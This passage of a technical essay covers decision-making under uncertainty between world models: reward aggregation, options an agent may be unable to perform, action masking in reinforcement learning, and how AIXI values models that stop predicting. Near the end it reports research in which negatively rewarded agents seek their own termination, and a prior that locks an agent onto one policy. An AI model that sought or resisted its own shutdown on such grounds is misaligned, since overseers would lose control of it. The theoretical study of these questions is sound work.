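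The rewards have to be on one scale from the start. Bovy and colleagues warn that if one expert uses large rewards, the policy may be biased towards that expert's model, and they suggest that the experts calibrate their rewards together. The press-and-wait example without a sensor also shows a bias, but its direction depends on whether the large numbers are gains or losses. If waiting in Model 2 gives a reward of 9 instead of 1, the agent's best policy is to press with probability 0.9. The agent can neglect Model 2 because its reward is so large, so the policy favours Model 1. With large losses, the bias is towards the model with the larger numbers, as Bovy and colleagues describe. If the right action gives a reward of 0 in both models, while the wrong one gives −1 in Model 1 and −9 in Model 2, the agent presses with probability only 0.1, which favours Model 2.

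The rule needs a common zero as well as a common unit, unlike a weighted sum of values, where the zero point doesn't matter. For example, adding 1 to both of Model 2's original rewards makes a press worth 1 there and a wait worth 2. The agent then never does better under Model 1 than under Model 2, so it always presses.

A single pessimistic expert can also make the rule useless. Suppose the reward in Model 3 is 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a guarantee of 0, so the agent has no reason to follow even an accurate sensor.

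Some researchers working with the same kind of models minimise *regret* instead, as Bovy and colleagues mention. A policy's regret in a model is the difference between its value and the best value that any policy achieves there. Model 3 then doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every policy has a regret of 0 in it. Following the sensor with accuracy 0.9 has a regret of 0.1 in each of the other two models. Adding a constant to a model's rewards doesn't change the regret either, but the unit in which rewards are measured still matters. Without a sensor, a reward of 9 for waiting in Model 2 makes the agent press with probability 0.1, so under this rule large gains do pull the policy towards the expert who reports them.

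## When a model says an action cannot be performed

Critch's weighted sum and the max-min rule both need a value for every policy in every model. Model B, in which a latch locks the button whenever the sensor shows dark, has no value for a policy that calls for a press after dark. It describes no outcome of such a press, so there is nothing to average or to compare with other models. (A model that merely predicts that the agent will never press is a different case, since the agent may still be able to.)

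Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people who are unsure of their own abilities. They disagree about whether a person's options are acts, attempts, decisions or something like motor commands, and each answer suggests a different way to treat Model B.

### Acts that may not succeed

Decision theory usually gives an act A the expected value

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, objects that this formula ignores the chance that the agent won't manage to do A. In his example, he would enjoy a movie more than a book at home, but he can only get to the movie by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The formula assumes that he goes, so the strike makes no difference to the result. Pollock calls the assumption that chosen acts always succeed *action omnipotence*.

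An obvious remedy is to evaluate attempts. Suppose someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes and $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed but might recover by then. The formula favours the right finger however unlikely it is to recover. But trying to wiggle it is worth $100 times the chance that the attempt works, which is more than $10 only if that chance is above 0.1.

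However, Pollock thinks people can't always try. If he shows you a wooden block, burns it in front of you and asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman, 2023) argues instead that a person can try to do something even if she believes success is impossible, and that anyone who tries to try succeeds in trying. Even if that is right about the block, Pollock has another argument. Some time always passes between choosing an act and starting it, and the agent may lose the ability to try in the meantime. For example, a player in a war game may plan an air attack and lose the plane before it takes off.

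Pollock therefore scores an act by

P(can try A) · [EV(try A) − EV(nothing | can try A)],

where the last term is the expected value of doing none of the available acts, given that the agent could have tried A. To see why he subtracts it, suppose you receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would bring another $10, but there is only an even chance that you will be able to try it. Act B is certain to bring another $1. If you multiply the total payoffs by the chances, A gets 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B gets 11, which favours the wrong act. If you multiply only the gains, A gets 5 and B gets 1.

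Pollock proves that ranking acts by this score is the same as ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A, and otherwise do nothing" by their expected value. The score therefore treats an agent that can't try as if it had chosen to do nothing. That is reasonable for the lost plane, but not for an obstacle that reacts to the choice. In an example philosophers often discuss, based on a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt, a demon watches a person's brain and strikes her down if she is about to choose A. Doing nothing would not provoke the demon, so Pollock's score leaves out the harm.

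### Decisions as options

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, asks what a person ought to do given what she believes. He sets three requirements for her options:

- She is able to do whatever counts as an option for her.
- She believes that she is able to do it.
- Anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

In Hedden's main example, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. Fording it would be best, and she is able to, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not crossing, so he concludes that fording the creek is not one of her options. He then gives Jane a twin with the same beliefs and desires who cannot ford her own creek. If their options differed, Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, but neither could tell which applied to her.

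Hedden concludes that options are decisions. Jane can decide to ford the creek or to turn back, whether or not she would reach the other side. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes she would then fail to do it. If Bratman is right, a person's beliefs determine which decisions she can make, and decisions meet all three requirements.

Deciding can have effects of its own. In another of Hedden's examples, you would like to stay home from church, but you believe God punishes people who decide to stay home and forgives people who forget or oversleep. Staying home may have a high expected value if you would most likely do it by oversleeping, but that gives you no reason to decide to stay home. Evaluating the decision itself gives the correct result.

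Pollock uses a similar case to argue that the effects of deciding to do something are the wrong basis for judging whether to do it. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty, yet running itself might have neither effect. Hedden's treatment seems better when the question is what to choose, because someone who runs on purpose has to decide to run, and so faces the anger anyway.

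A list of decisions can also include some that the agent can't make. Hedden cites a puzzle by Gregory Kavka in which someone will pay you a large sum for deciding now to drink a mild toxin in an hour. You get the money even if you don't drink it. But if you believe you would refuse when the time came, it seems you can't decide to drink it.

This matters for policies because they extend over many steps. Hedden discusses a professor who believes that if he accepts an invitation to write an article, he will never write it. It would be best for him to accept and write the article, and worst to accept and not write it. On Bratman's view, he can't decide to accept and write, so he ought to decline. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects to abandon a policy halfway can't now decide to follow it, even if it could perform every step.

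### Koon's case against internal options

Frankfurt's demon is a problem for the third requirement because a person's beliefs and desires do not determine whether a demon is watching her. Hedden replies that if a demon would block her decision, she lacks a capacity that anyone must have to be subject to the demands of rationality.

In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues that this excuses too much. Suppose someone can invest her savings wisely, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to her, a guardian angel would stop her from deciding to jump but doesn't care about her finances. She buys the tickets, and the angel does nothing. Buying them was still a mistake, and the angel's presence doesn't excuse it.

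In later work, Hedden limited the exemption to cases where the demon would block the option that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that would block the wise investment. Jumping into the woodchipper would still be irrational, so the demands of rationality must still apply. Koon's solution removes only the options that would trigger the intervention. Koon concedes an awkward result. If the saver buys lottery tickets because she likes to gamble, and the imp would have stopped her from investing, she has chosen the best option she had.

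Koon also has a more general argument that requires no demon:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who dies immediately afterwards.
2. Acting takes time, and so does deciding, so the dying agent can't do either.
3. If options require ability, the dying agent has no options.
4. If agents in the same mental state have the same options, then no agent ever has any.

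The conclusion is absurd, so one of the two conditions in steps 3 and 4 must be dropped. Koon keeps the ability condition, because without it a person could be at fault for failing to cure cancer.

The argument depends on a strict sense of "can". In a looser sense, someone can play the piano even when there is no piano around, and the dying agent can still decide and keeps its options. But an agent with an option in this looser sense may be unable to carry it out, which the ability requirement was meant to prevent.

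Koon proposes that options are combinations of the smallest movements the agent consciously controls, such as those of single muscles. A combination counts only if the agent can actually perform it, since two movements may be possible separately but not together. This resembles a list of motor outputs, but an agent that is unsure between Model A and Model B can't determine the list, because the two models imply different ones. It would have to know which model is correct before it could choose. Such an agent needs a list it can identify from its own state, and Koon's argument implies that no such list can guarantee success.

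### Motor commands as options

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) also wants options that the agent can identify without knowing what the world will allow. The paper begins with a robot that can send its motors a command that normally moves it left. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to interference, such as a slippery floor or a glass wall. "Move left" is then a bad description of its option, because evaluating it would mean assuming that nothing interferes.

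The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that an option could be a gamble. In this case, the robot's option would be to move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. Schwarz asks where the robot would get these probabilities, which have to change when it learns more about the floor.

He responds by giving each motor command its own symbol. If L is the command, the robot's probabilities include a symbol L\*, and choosing L\* sends the command. The symbol describes nothing else about the world. The robot learns from experience that it moves left with probability 0.8 given L\*, and it can lower this figure to 0.5 if it finds out the floor is slippery. When it chooses, it becomes certain of L\* but remains unsure whether it will move.

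Schwarz suggests modelling people in the same way, with internal "control states" instead of motor commands. These states are a kind of decision, but the person doesn't need a description of them. In an example Schwarz borrows from Jeffrey, a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind is choosing between thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. The marksman couldn't describe his decision precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones, and he couldn't be certain that any such description was true. Control states avoid both problems because they are symbols without content.

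The demon is a problem here too. If it strikes down anyone who is about to decide to turn left, it will strike down a rational person who has good reason to turn left. Turning left therefore seems to be one of her options, even though she can't choose it. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions.

### Four repairs for Model B

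The agent with the press-or-wait device can deal with forbidden presses in at least four ways. In an invented example, the agent has credence 0.1 in Model B and 0.9 in the copy of Model A in which the sensor swaps light and dark, and it is choosing among the four policies that begin with a wait. In the copy of Model A, a press after dark adds 3.5 to a policy's value and a press after light subtracts 3.5. In Model B, a press after light adds 1. Waiting adds nothing in either model, and values in both models are in the same unit.

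The last four columns of the table show how the agent would value each policy after each repair.

| After light | After dark | Copy of Model A | Model B | Drop the policy | Leave out Model B | Treat as a wait | Send the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | 0 | impossible | dropped | 0 | 0.1 | −3.9 |
| press | wait | −3.5 | 1 | −3.05 | −3.05 | −3.05 | −3.05 |
| wait | press | 3.5 | impossible | dropped | 3.5 | 3.15 | −0.85 |
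| wait | wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent could **drop the policy**, keeping only the policies that every model permits. It would then always wait, because Model B rules out the policy that the copy favours. It would do so even if its credence in Model B were one in a million, so this repair favours the most restrictive model.

The share of policies lost grows with the number of steps. Model B permits half of the two-step policies, but the same ban on pressing after dark would leave only 16 of the 128 three-step policies and fewer than one in 10¹⁵³ of the ten-step policies. These counts may overstate the loss, since a good policy can remain. But a model in which the button is permanently stuck leaves only "always wait", and if another model rules out waiting, no policy is left.

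Schwarz discusses the same idea as a condition he calls *Modal Certainty*, under which something is an option only if the agent is certain that it can do it. He objects that agents are rarely entitled to such certainty. He gives a little credence to the possibility that he is a brain in a vat without arms, so under this condition raising his arms would not be an option for him.

One repair is to leave out Model B. The agent values a policy using only the models that permit it, and rescales their weights to add up to 1. This favours permissive models. For a single press in the dark, it gives the same result as the formula for EV(A). If the agent presses, Model B must be false, so its probability drops out. The repair therefore has the same fault as ignoring the bus strike.

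It also favours policies that are impossible in bad worlds. If everything in Model B were worth 50 less, "always wait" would fall from 0 to −5, but "always press" would stay at 0 because Model B doesn't count towards it. The agent would then prefer to press, although the loss has nothing to do with pressing. Schwarz describes a similar mistake in which raising one's arms, if it counts as an option, looks attractive because only people with working arms can do it. Under the max-min rule, being impossible in the worst model could likewise improve a policy's guarantee.

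**Treating the forbidden press as a wait** gives "wait on light, press on dark" the same value in Model B as "always wait", and the agent values the first policy at 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. Pollock's score gives the same number if the agent can't try to press when the button is locked. This repair favors risky policies, because it scores a blocked press no worse than a wait. If the motor strains against the lock, the valuation leaves out the damage. The repair also requires an action that does nothing, which some interfaces lack.

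In De Blanc's corridors, a move against an end wall similarly leaves the agent where it is, but there the model itself predicts this result, so nobody had to add it afterwards to fill a gap.

"Press" now means **sending a press signal** to the motor, as in Schwarz's account, so each model has to include what follows from the signal. If nothing happens when the button is locked, the values are the same as for a wait. In the table, the motor burns out instead, which lowers the value of "wait on light, press on dark" in Model B by 40. The policy's overall value is then 3.15 − 4 = −0.85, so the agent always waits.

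Unlike the veto, this result depends on the agent's credences. If its credence in Model B were below about 0.08, it would take the risk. The rule favours neither restrictive nor permissive models, but whoever supplies the missing prediction has considerable influence. With a credence of 0.1 in Model B, for example, the agent will not press in the dark if the expected damage is above 31.5.

### Masks and penalties

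Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have compared two ways to handle forbidden actions. One is to remove them from the agent's choices with a *mask*. The other is to leave them available and give the agent a negative reward for choosing one.

A common kind of mask works on the scores from which the agent calculates its probabilities. If action i has score zᵢ, the agent chooses it with probability

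e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all actions. As *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains, the mask replaces the score of a forbidden action with a large negative number. For example, if "press" and "wait" both have a score of 0, each has probability 0.5. Changing the score of "press" to −20 lowers its probability to about two in a billion.

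*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) is an early comparison of masking invalid actions and penalizing them. Policy gradient algorithms improve a policy by small changes that should increase its expected reward, and Huang and Ontañón showed that these changes remain valid with a mask. In their experiments, masking continued to work well as the space of invalid actions grew, but penalties did not, and agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even the first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after it was removed.

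Penalties could fail this way because an untrained agent rarely reaches a reward. If only 10 of 1,000 actions are valid at each step, an agent that chooses at random picks a valid one 1% of the time. If the first reward requires three valid actions in a row, the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, and until then it receives almost only penalties.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) also reports that masking consistently outperforms penalties, and identifies another cause of the gap. An agent without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid. Because the agent's neural network uses the same parameters for many states, the action also becomes less likely in states the agent has not yet visited, including some where it is valid. For one class of policies, the paper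 proves an exponentially shrinking bound on the action's probability in those states. With the device, an agent penalized for pressing in the dark could stop pressing in the light before it has learned what pressing does there. Encouraging the agent to keep its choices random protects valid actions but makes learning less efficient.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) objects to penalties because they mix two kinds of information. Whether an action is permissible is a fixed fact about the state, while rewards can vary by chance. Treating permissibility as part of the reward makes permissibility harder to learn.

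Masks and penalties differ less in the final policies they produce. In *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, a forbidden action brings a fixed penalty and ends the run. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never chooses a forbidden action, which is what a mask would ensure. Likewise, in the signal repair, if Model B predicted an unlimited loss from a signal to a locked button, the agent would never send one in the dark.

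The results favour using masks to train an agent, but a mask needs an agreed list of forbidden actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) mentions that designers can write this list by hand from what they know about the task, or a model can learn it. An agent that is unsure between Model A and Model B has two conflicting lists, because Model A allows every press and Model B forbids a press after dark. If the agent applies both lists, Model B's veto returns. If it applies neither, Model B has no outcome for some policies. To learn which list is correct, the agent may have to send a press signal in the dark and observe the result.

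### Whether the signal can be sent

The signal reading works for Model B only if someone adds a prediction about what the signal does to a locked button. Until then, a policy that presses after dark is undefined in Model B rather than impossible. This is still progress, because whether the motor burns out is a question about the device that an engineer could test.

A model may also rule out the signal itself. In one such model, the wire to the motor comes loose whenever the sensor shows dark, so the agent's program still selects "press" but no signal reaches the motor. The same repair works if "press" means that the program selects the action. Another model may rule out even the selection, because the agent's processor shuts down whenever the program is about to select "press".

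Whole policies have an advantage here over single decisions, because a later obstruction is one of the things that can happen under a policy adopted at the start. The model with the faulty processor can predict that an agent with the policy "wait on light, press on dark" shuts down if it sees dark, and can assign a value to that result. Some earlier definitions would need a small change, because the agent then outputs neither of its two actions at the second step. Mullen (2018) reaches a related position by treating options as counterfactuals, to allow for agents that are unsure which decisions they can make. On that account, an agent ought to do as much as it can of the best option. For a policy, this could mean following it until something gets in the way, although its value would still depend on what happens then.

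The remaining difficulty is a model in which the agent can't adopt the policy at all. Schwarz raises a version of this problem about someone who suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. The suspicion should count against turning left. But if she does decide to turn left, no demon stopped her, so the probability of the strike given her decision is 0 and the danger disappears from the calculation. The agent makes the same error when it leaves out Model B when evaluating policies that press in the dark.

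The signal reading therefore preserves the shared option space when models disagree about latches, walls and motors, provided that each model includes the effects of every signal. When they disagree about the agent's own machinery, the dispute is instead about whether the agent can send a signal or adopt a policy. That dispute is narrower, because models that differ about the rest of the world can still agree on what the agent can select. But Koon's dying agent can't select anything, so an agent that takes such a possibility seriously can't have a list of options that are all certain to be available.

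## AIXI and models that stop predicting

Model C, the summary of past runs of the press-or-wait device, permits every press but has no prediction for what follows a press at the first step. To compare all eight policies, the agent has to decide what value to assign to a missing prediction.

The same decision arises for AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has infinitely many candidate models, and some of them stop predicting after certain histories. The value assigned to a missing prediction can determine what AIXI does.

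### One interface for every computable model

AIXI repeatedly chooses an action and receives a *percept*, which is an observation together with a numerical reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes the candidate models as computer programs that read the agent's actions and output percepts. One program may simulate atoms and another may look up answers in a table, but all of them use the same actions and percepts.

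Simpler models get more weight. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of model ν, its weight is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Adding up the weighted models gives the mixture

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions).

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy in this mixture. This is Critch's construction with infinitely many models instead of two and credences instead of bargaining weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment.

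AIXI's percepts include the reward, so every model predicts rewards from the same set of numbers. The values of a policy in different models therefore share a scale, without the translation that de Blanc needed. However, the set includes no number for a run in which the next percept never arrives.

### Programs that never write the next percept

Suppose a program responds to a press by searching for a whole number with some property, and writes the next percept only when it finds one. If no such number exists, the search never ends. A model is *silent* after a history if it assigns zero probability to every next percept. It is partly silent if its probabilities add up to less than 1.

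Admitting only programs that always write the next percept does not solve the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, starting with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a computer could list exactly the programs that give an answer for every input, and call the functions they compute f₁, f₂, f₃, …. Define a new function by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A program can compute g for every input, so g should be on the list. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. Therefore, no computer can produce such a list.

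The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal method of inductive reasoning. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, a computer can generate a sequence that the method never learns to predict. At each step, the computer calculates the method's probabilities and continues the sequence with a digit to which the method gave at most 0.5. A mixture of all complete computable models would learn to predict every computable sequence, so the mixture cannot be computable.

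Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed an approach that also admits programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list these programs and approximate their mixture from below by running more and more of them for longer and longer. After an hour, it might have found a probability of at least 0.3 that the first observation is light and at least 0.2 that it is dark. Further computation may assign part of the remaining 0.5 to an observation, but part may never be assigned, and no general method can determine how large each part is.

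Removing the silent programs from the finished mixture can make its predictions harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the correct value, even if nobody knows when the guesses are close enough. They think any ideal meant to guide practical research should meet this condition. The predictions of Solomonoff's mixture meet it, but removing the silent programs makes them fail it for at least some choices of the programming language that determines the weights.

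AIXI therefore has to keep the models that stop predicting. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, because no algorithm can determine which programs give complete probabilities.

### Semimeasure loss

A function that assigns probabilities to sequences but may leave some probability unassigned is a *semimeasure*. The unassigned part is the *semimeasure loss*. After history h and action a, it is

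L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. In Model C, the loss is 1 after a press at the first step and 0 after a wait.

This is the loss at a single step, given that the agent has reached it. Wyeth and Hutter instead define the loss at a sequence x as

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xy),

where y runs over the possible next symbols. This also counts the probability of reaching x. If a model gives x a probability of 0.4 and then leaves a quarter of the next step unassigned, the loss is 0.25 by the first formula and 0.1 by the second.

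A mixture's loss at a step is the average of its models' losses, weighted by the agent's current credences. If the agent has a credence of 0.8 in Model A and 0.2 in Model C, the loss after a press at the first step is 0.2.

### Silence as the end of the interaction

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. By death they mean only that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to act on, so the interaction stops.

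They also describe death in a second way and prove that it leads to the same behaviour. The method turns any model with missing probability into a complete one:

1. Add a new percept, which carries a reward of 0.
2. At each step, give the new percept exactly the probability that the original model left unassigned.
3. Once the new percept has appeared, let it appear at every later step, whatever the agent does.

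Every policy has the same value in both models. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its discount and probability. Histories without the new percept contribute the same amounts as before, and the new percept contributes only zeros. An agent with a partly silent model therefore behaves as if silence led to a permanent state with reward 0, although the original model contains no such state.

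Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how this affects a choice. The agent can take action 1 or 2, and the reward equals the action's number. After action 2, there is a 1/2 probability that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The reward at step t is discounted by a factor of 2⁻ᵗ.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives the percept at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the reward in it is 2. The value is therefore

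2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

Action 1 is better, because the larger reward does not make up for the risk of losing all later ones.

This calculation counts rewards received before the interaction ends. Hutter's original definition for an agent with no fixed lifetime counts only histories that never end. Under that definition, always taking action 2 would be worth 0, because the interaction is certain to end eventually.

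Leike and Hutter give a starker example of the problem with that definition. One action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other brings a tiny reward and then nothing, but the environment continues forever. The original definition favours the second action, however small its reward. Leike and Hutter therefore also study a definition that counts every reward received, under which near-optimal policies are limit computable. Martin and colleagues use that definition too, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues still gives the original one.

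*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also applies the idea of termination to policies. A policy that leaves some probability unassigned represents an agent that may fail to act at some step and then cease to exist. The formalism can therefore represent the processor's shutdown before it can select "press" as missing probability in the agent's policy.

### The hidden zero

Because the implicit reward is 0, whether the agent seeks or avoids silence depends on the sign of its other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about this for an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not 0.

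- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to lead to immediate silence. Such an action is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available, because all the alternatives are worth less than 0.

The theorems cover only certain death, but the hidden zero also matters when death is merely possible. Suppose someone adds a constant c to every reward. The value of a policy π then rises by c · S(π), where

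S(π) = Σ γₜ · P(the percept at step t arrives),

and γₜ is the discount at step t. In a complete model, every percept arrives, so S is the same for all policies and their ranking stays the same. If a model is partly silent, S is larger for policies that keep the interaction going. Raising all the rewards then favours safe policies, and lowering them favours risky ones.

In the perilous environment, S is 1 for always taking action 1 and 1/3 for always taking action 2. After the change, the two policies are worth 1 + c and 2/3 + c/3, which are equal when c is −1/2. Subtracting 1 from each reward is therefore enough to reverse the choice. The rewards become 0 and 1, action 1 is worth 0, and action 2 is worth 1/3. No reward is negative, and the environment is just as dangerous as before. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless because it leaves 0 unchanged.)

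Putting rewards between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1 changes the end of the model's predictions from the worst outcome for the agent into the best, even though a designer might regard the choice of range as a matter of convenience. Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety mechanism, because an agent with negative rewards would try to end its own operation once it was competent enough. They concede that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

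When rewards are non-negative, a model that stops predicting can have the opposite effect and keep an agent on one policy forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior", which gives a very high weight to a model that predicts a reward of 0 forever after any departure from some arbitrary policy. If that policy does reasonably well in the actual environment, AIXI keeps following it, even if another policy would do much better. By the equivalence that Martin and colleagues prove, a program that loops forever after any departure has the same effect without predicting a punishment.

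### Survival as evidence

AIXI's estimate of the loss changes as it gains experience. Suppose two models predict the same percepts in the same proportions, but one leaves half the probability unassigned at every step. That model gives each percept half the probability that the complete model does, so every percept the agent receives halves its weight relative to the complete model's. After ten percepts, its relative weight has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

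Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the actual environment is risky, and the agent's candidate models include both this environment and a copy whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The evidence can then only favour the copy over the original, because only the agent's death could favour the original, and the agent can't learn from its own death. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimated probability of silence on the path it takes approaches 0, however dangerous the environment is.

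The result applies only to the path the agent takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and another takes the agent over a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence about the cliff and may continue to predict that jumping would be fatal. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) makes the more general point that accurate predictions on visited histories do not establish the value of untried actions.

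How the agent treats models that stop predicting still matters after it gains experience. Such a model loses weight if the agent reaches a history where the model has no predictions and then receives a percept. But the agent may avoid those histories because of the value it assigns to missing predictions, in which case the model keeps its weight.

### Silence as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. A program stuck in a loop may just be a poor predictor. They propose that the missing probability could instead represent total ignorance about what happens next.

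On this reading, a model that leaves some probability unassigned stands for a set of complete probability distributions. A distribution belongs to the set if it gives every event at least the probability the model gives it. For example, suppose a model gives light a probability of 0.5 and dark 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The set contains every distribution in which light has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and dark has the rest.

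Such sets are called *credal sets*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes them as a simple way to represent uncertainty that no single distribution can capture. Methods based on credal sets evaluate a choice by its lowest expected value over the set.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate this lowest value with the *Choquet integral*. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

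∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

The formula takes the probability that the model definitely gives to a utility of at least b, and integrates it over all levels b. Suppose light brings a utility of 10 and dark brings 4. The utility is at least 4 in any case, so the levels from 0 to 4 have probability 1 and contribute 4. The levels from 4 to 10 have probability 0.5 and contribute 3. The total is 7, the same as the expected utility if all the missing probability went to dark (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4). With a complete model, the integral is the ordinary expected utility.

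The rule that Bovy and colleagues apply to a list of experts' models also maximizes the worst-case value. Here the worst case covers only the gaps within each model. The agent can still average over the models using its credences, because the Choquet value in a mixture is the weighted average of the values in its models. The agent is therefore pessimistic about missing predictions but not about which model is correct.

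### Agreement with the standard value

Under the usual assumptions about AIXI, an agent makes the same choices whether it interprets the end of a model's predictions as termination or as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the standard value. The worst that can happen after the predictions stop is then a reward of 0 forever, which is also what the percept added by Martin and colleagues brings. An agent can therefore assign a value of 0 to whatever follows the predictions without believing that it will die.

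The perilous environment does not satisfy the second condition because its only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet value of action 2 is therefore higher than 2/3. At step t, the agent gets 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ and in the worst case gets 1 otherwise. The value of always taking action 2 is then

Σ 2⁻ᵗ · (1 + 2⁻ᵗ) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3,

so action 2 is better than action 1. If the interface also allowed a reward of 0, the value of action 2 would fall back to 2/3, even if no action ever produced that reward. A percept that none of the models predicts can therefore change the choice just by being on the list.

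Another way to treat the missing probability is *Solomonoff normalisation*, which rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. In the perilous environment, normalisation raises the probability of the percept that follows action 2 from 1/2 to 1. Always taking action 2 then brings a reward of 2 at every step and has a value of 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, which also reverses the choice.

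| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only histories that never end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| End the interaction and keep earlier rewards | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Assume the worst, with 0 as a possible reward | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Assume the worst, with 1 as the lowest reward | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Rescale the remaining probability | 1 | 2 | 2 |

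In a mixture, rescaling ignores the models that stop predicting after an action, which is the same fault as leaving out Model B when a policy calls for a forbidden press. Suppose models with 99.9% of the agent's credence stop predicting after a press, and the rest predict a reward of 10. Rescaling makes the press worth 10, although the models that predict this reward have only 0.1% of the agent's credence. If stopping means termination, the press is worth 0.01.

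Someone who thinks silence is uninformative could reply that it shouldn't count against a press at all. Wyeth and Hutter have some sympathy with this reply, admitting that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification, but don't think there is a standard one yet.

### What the Choquet integral cannot express

Termination and the Choquet integral no longer give the same values when rewards can be negative. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 0. If silence ends the interaction, the agent keeps its total so far, which no continuation could increase. The Choquet integral is instead computed from the worst continuation, a reward of −1 at every later step. An agent that uses the integral therefore avoids silence, while an agent that expects termination seeks it. No Choquet integral of the reward sum reproduces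 the values of the agent that expects termination.

This is an advantage if the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary. Adding a constant c to every possible reward also adds it to the worst one, so all policies gain the same amount. In the perilous environment, the Choquet values of the two policies become 1 + c and 4/3 + c, so action 2 stays better for any c.

Wyeth and Hutter also want AIXI to be able to pursue goals other than reward, so they replace the sum of rewards with a utility function on whole histories. If missing probability means termination, a designer has to assign utilities to histories that end as well as to those that continue forever, and can choose both freely. For example, a designer who wants an agent to finish a task and then stop could assign utility 1 to a history that ends on completion and 0.5 to every history that continues after it. The Choquet integral cannot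 represent this preference, because it assigns a terminated history the utility of its worst continuation.

However, the termination reading can represent everything the Choquet integral can if the designer gives each history that ends the utility of its worst continuation. It is therefore more flexible, but this doesn't make it more likely that a program that stops predicting describes a real ending.

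Under either reading, the utility function must be continuous, which means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to utility. Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong without this condition. In their example, an agent gets 1 − 1/t, with no discount, if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, so there is no best policy.

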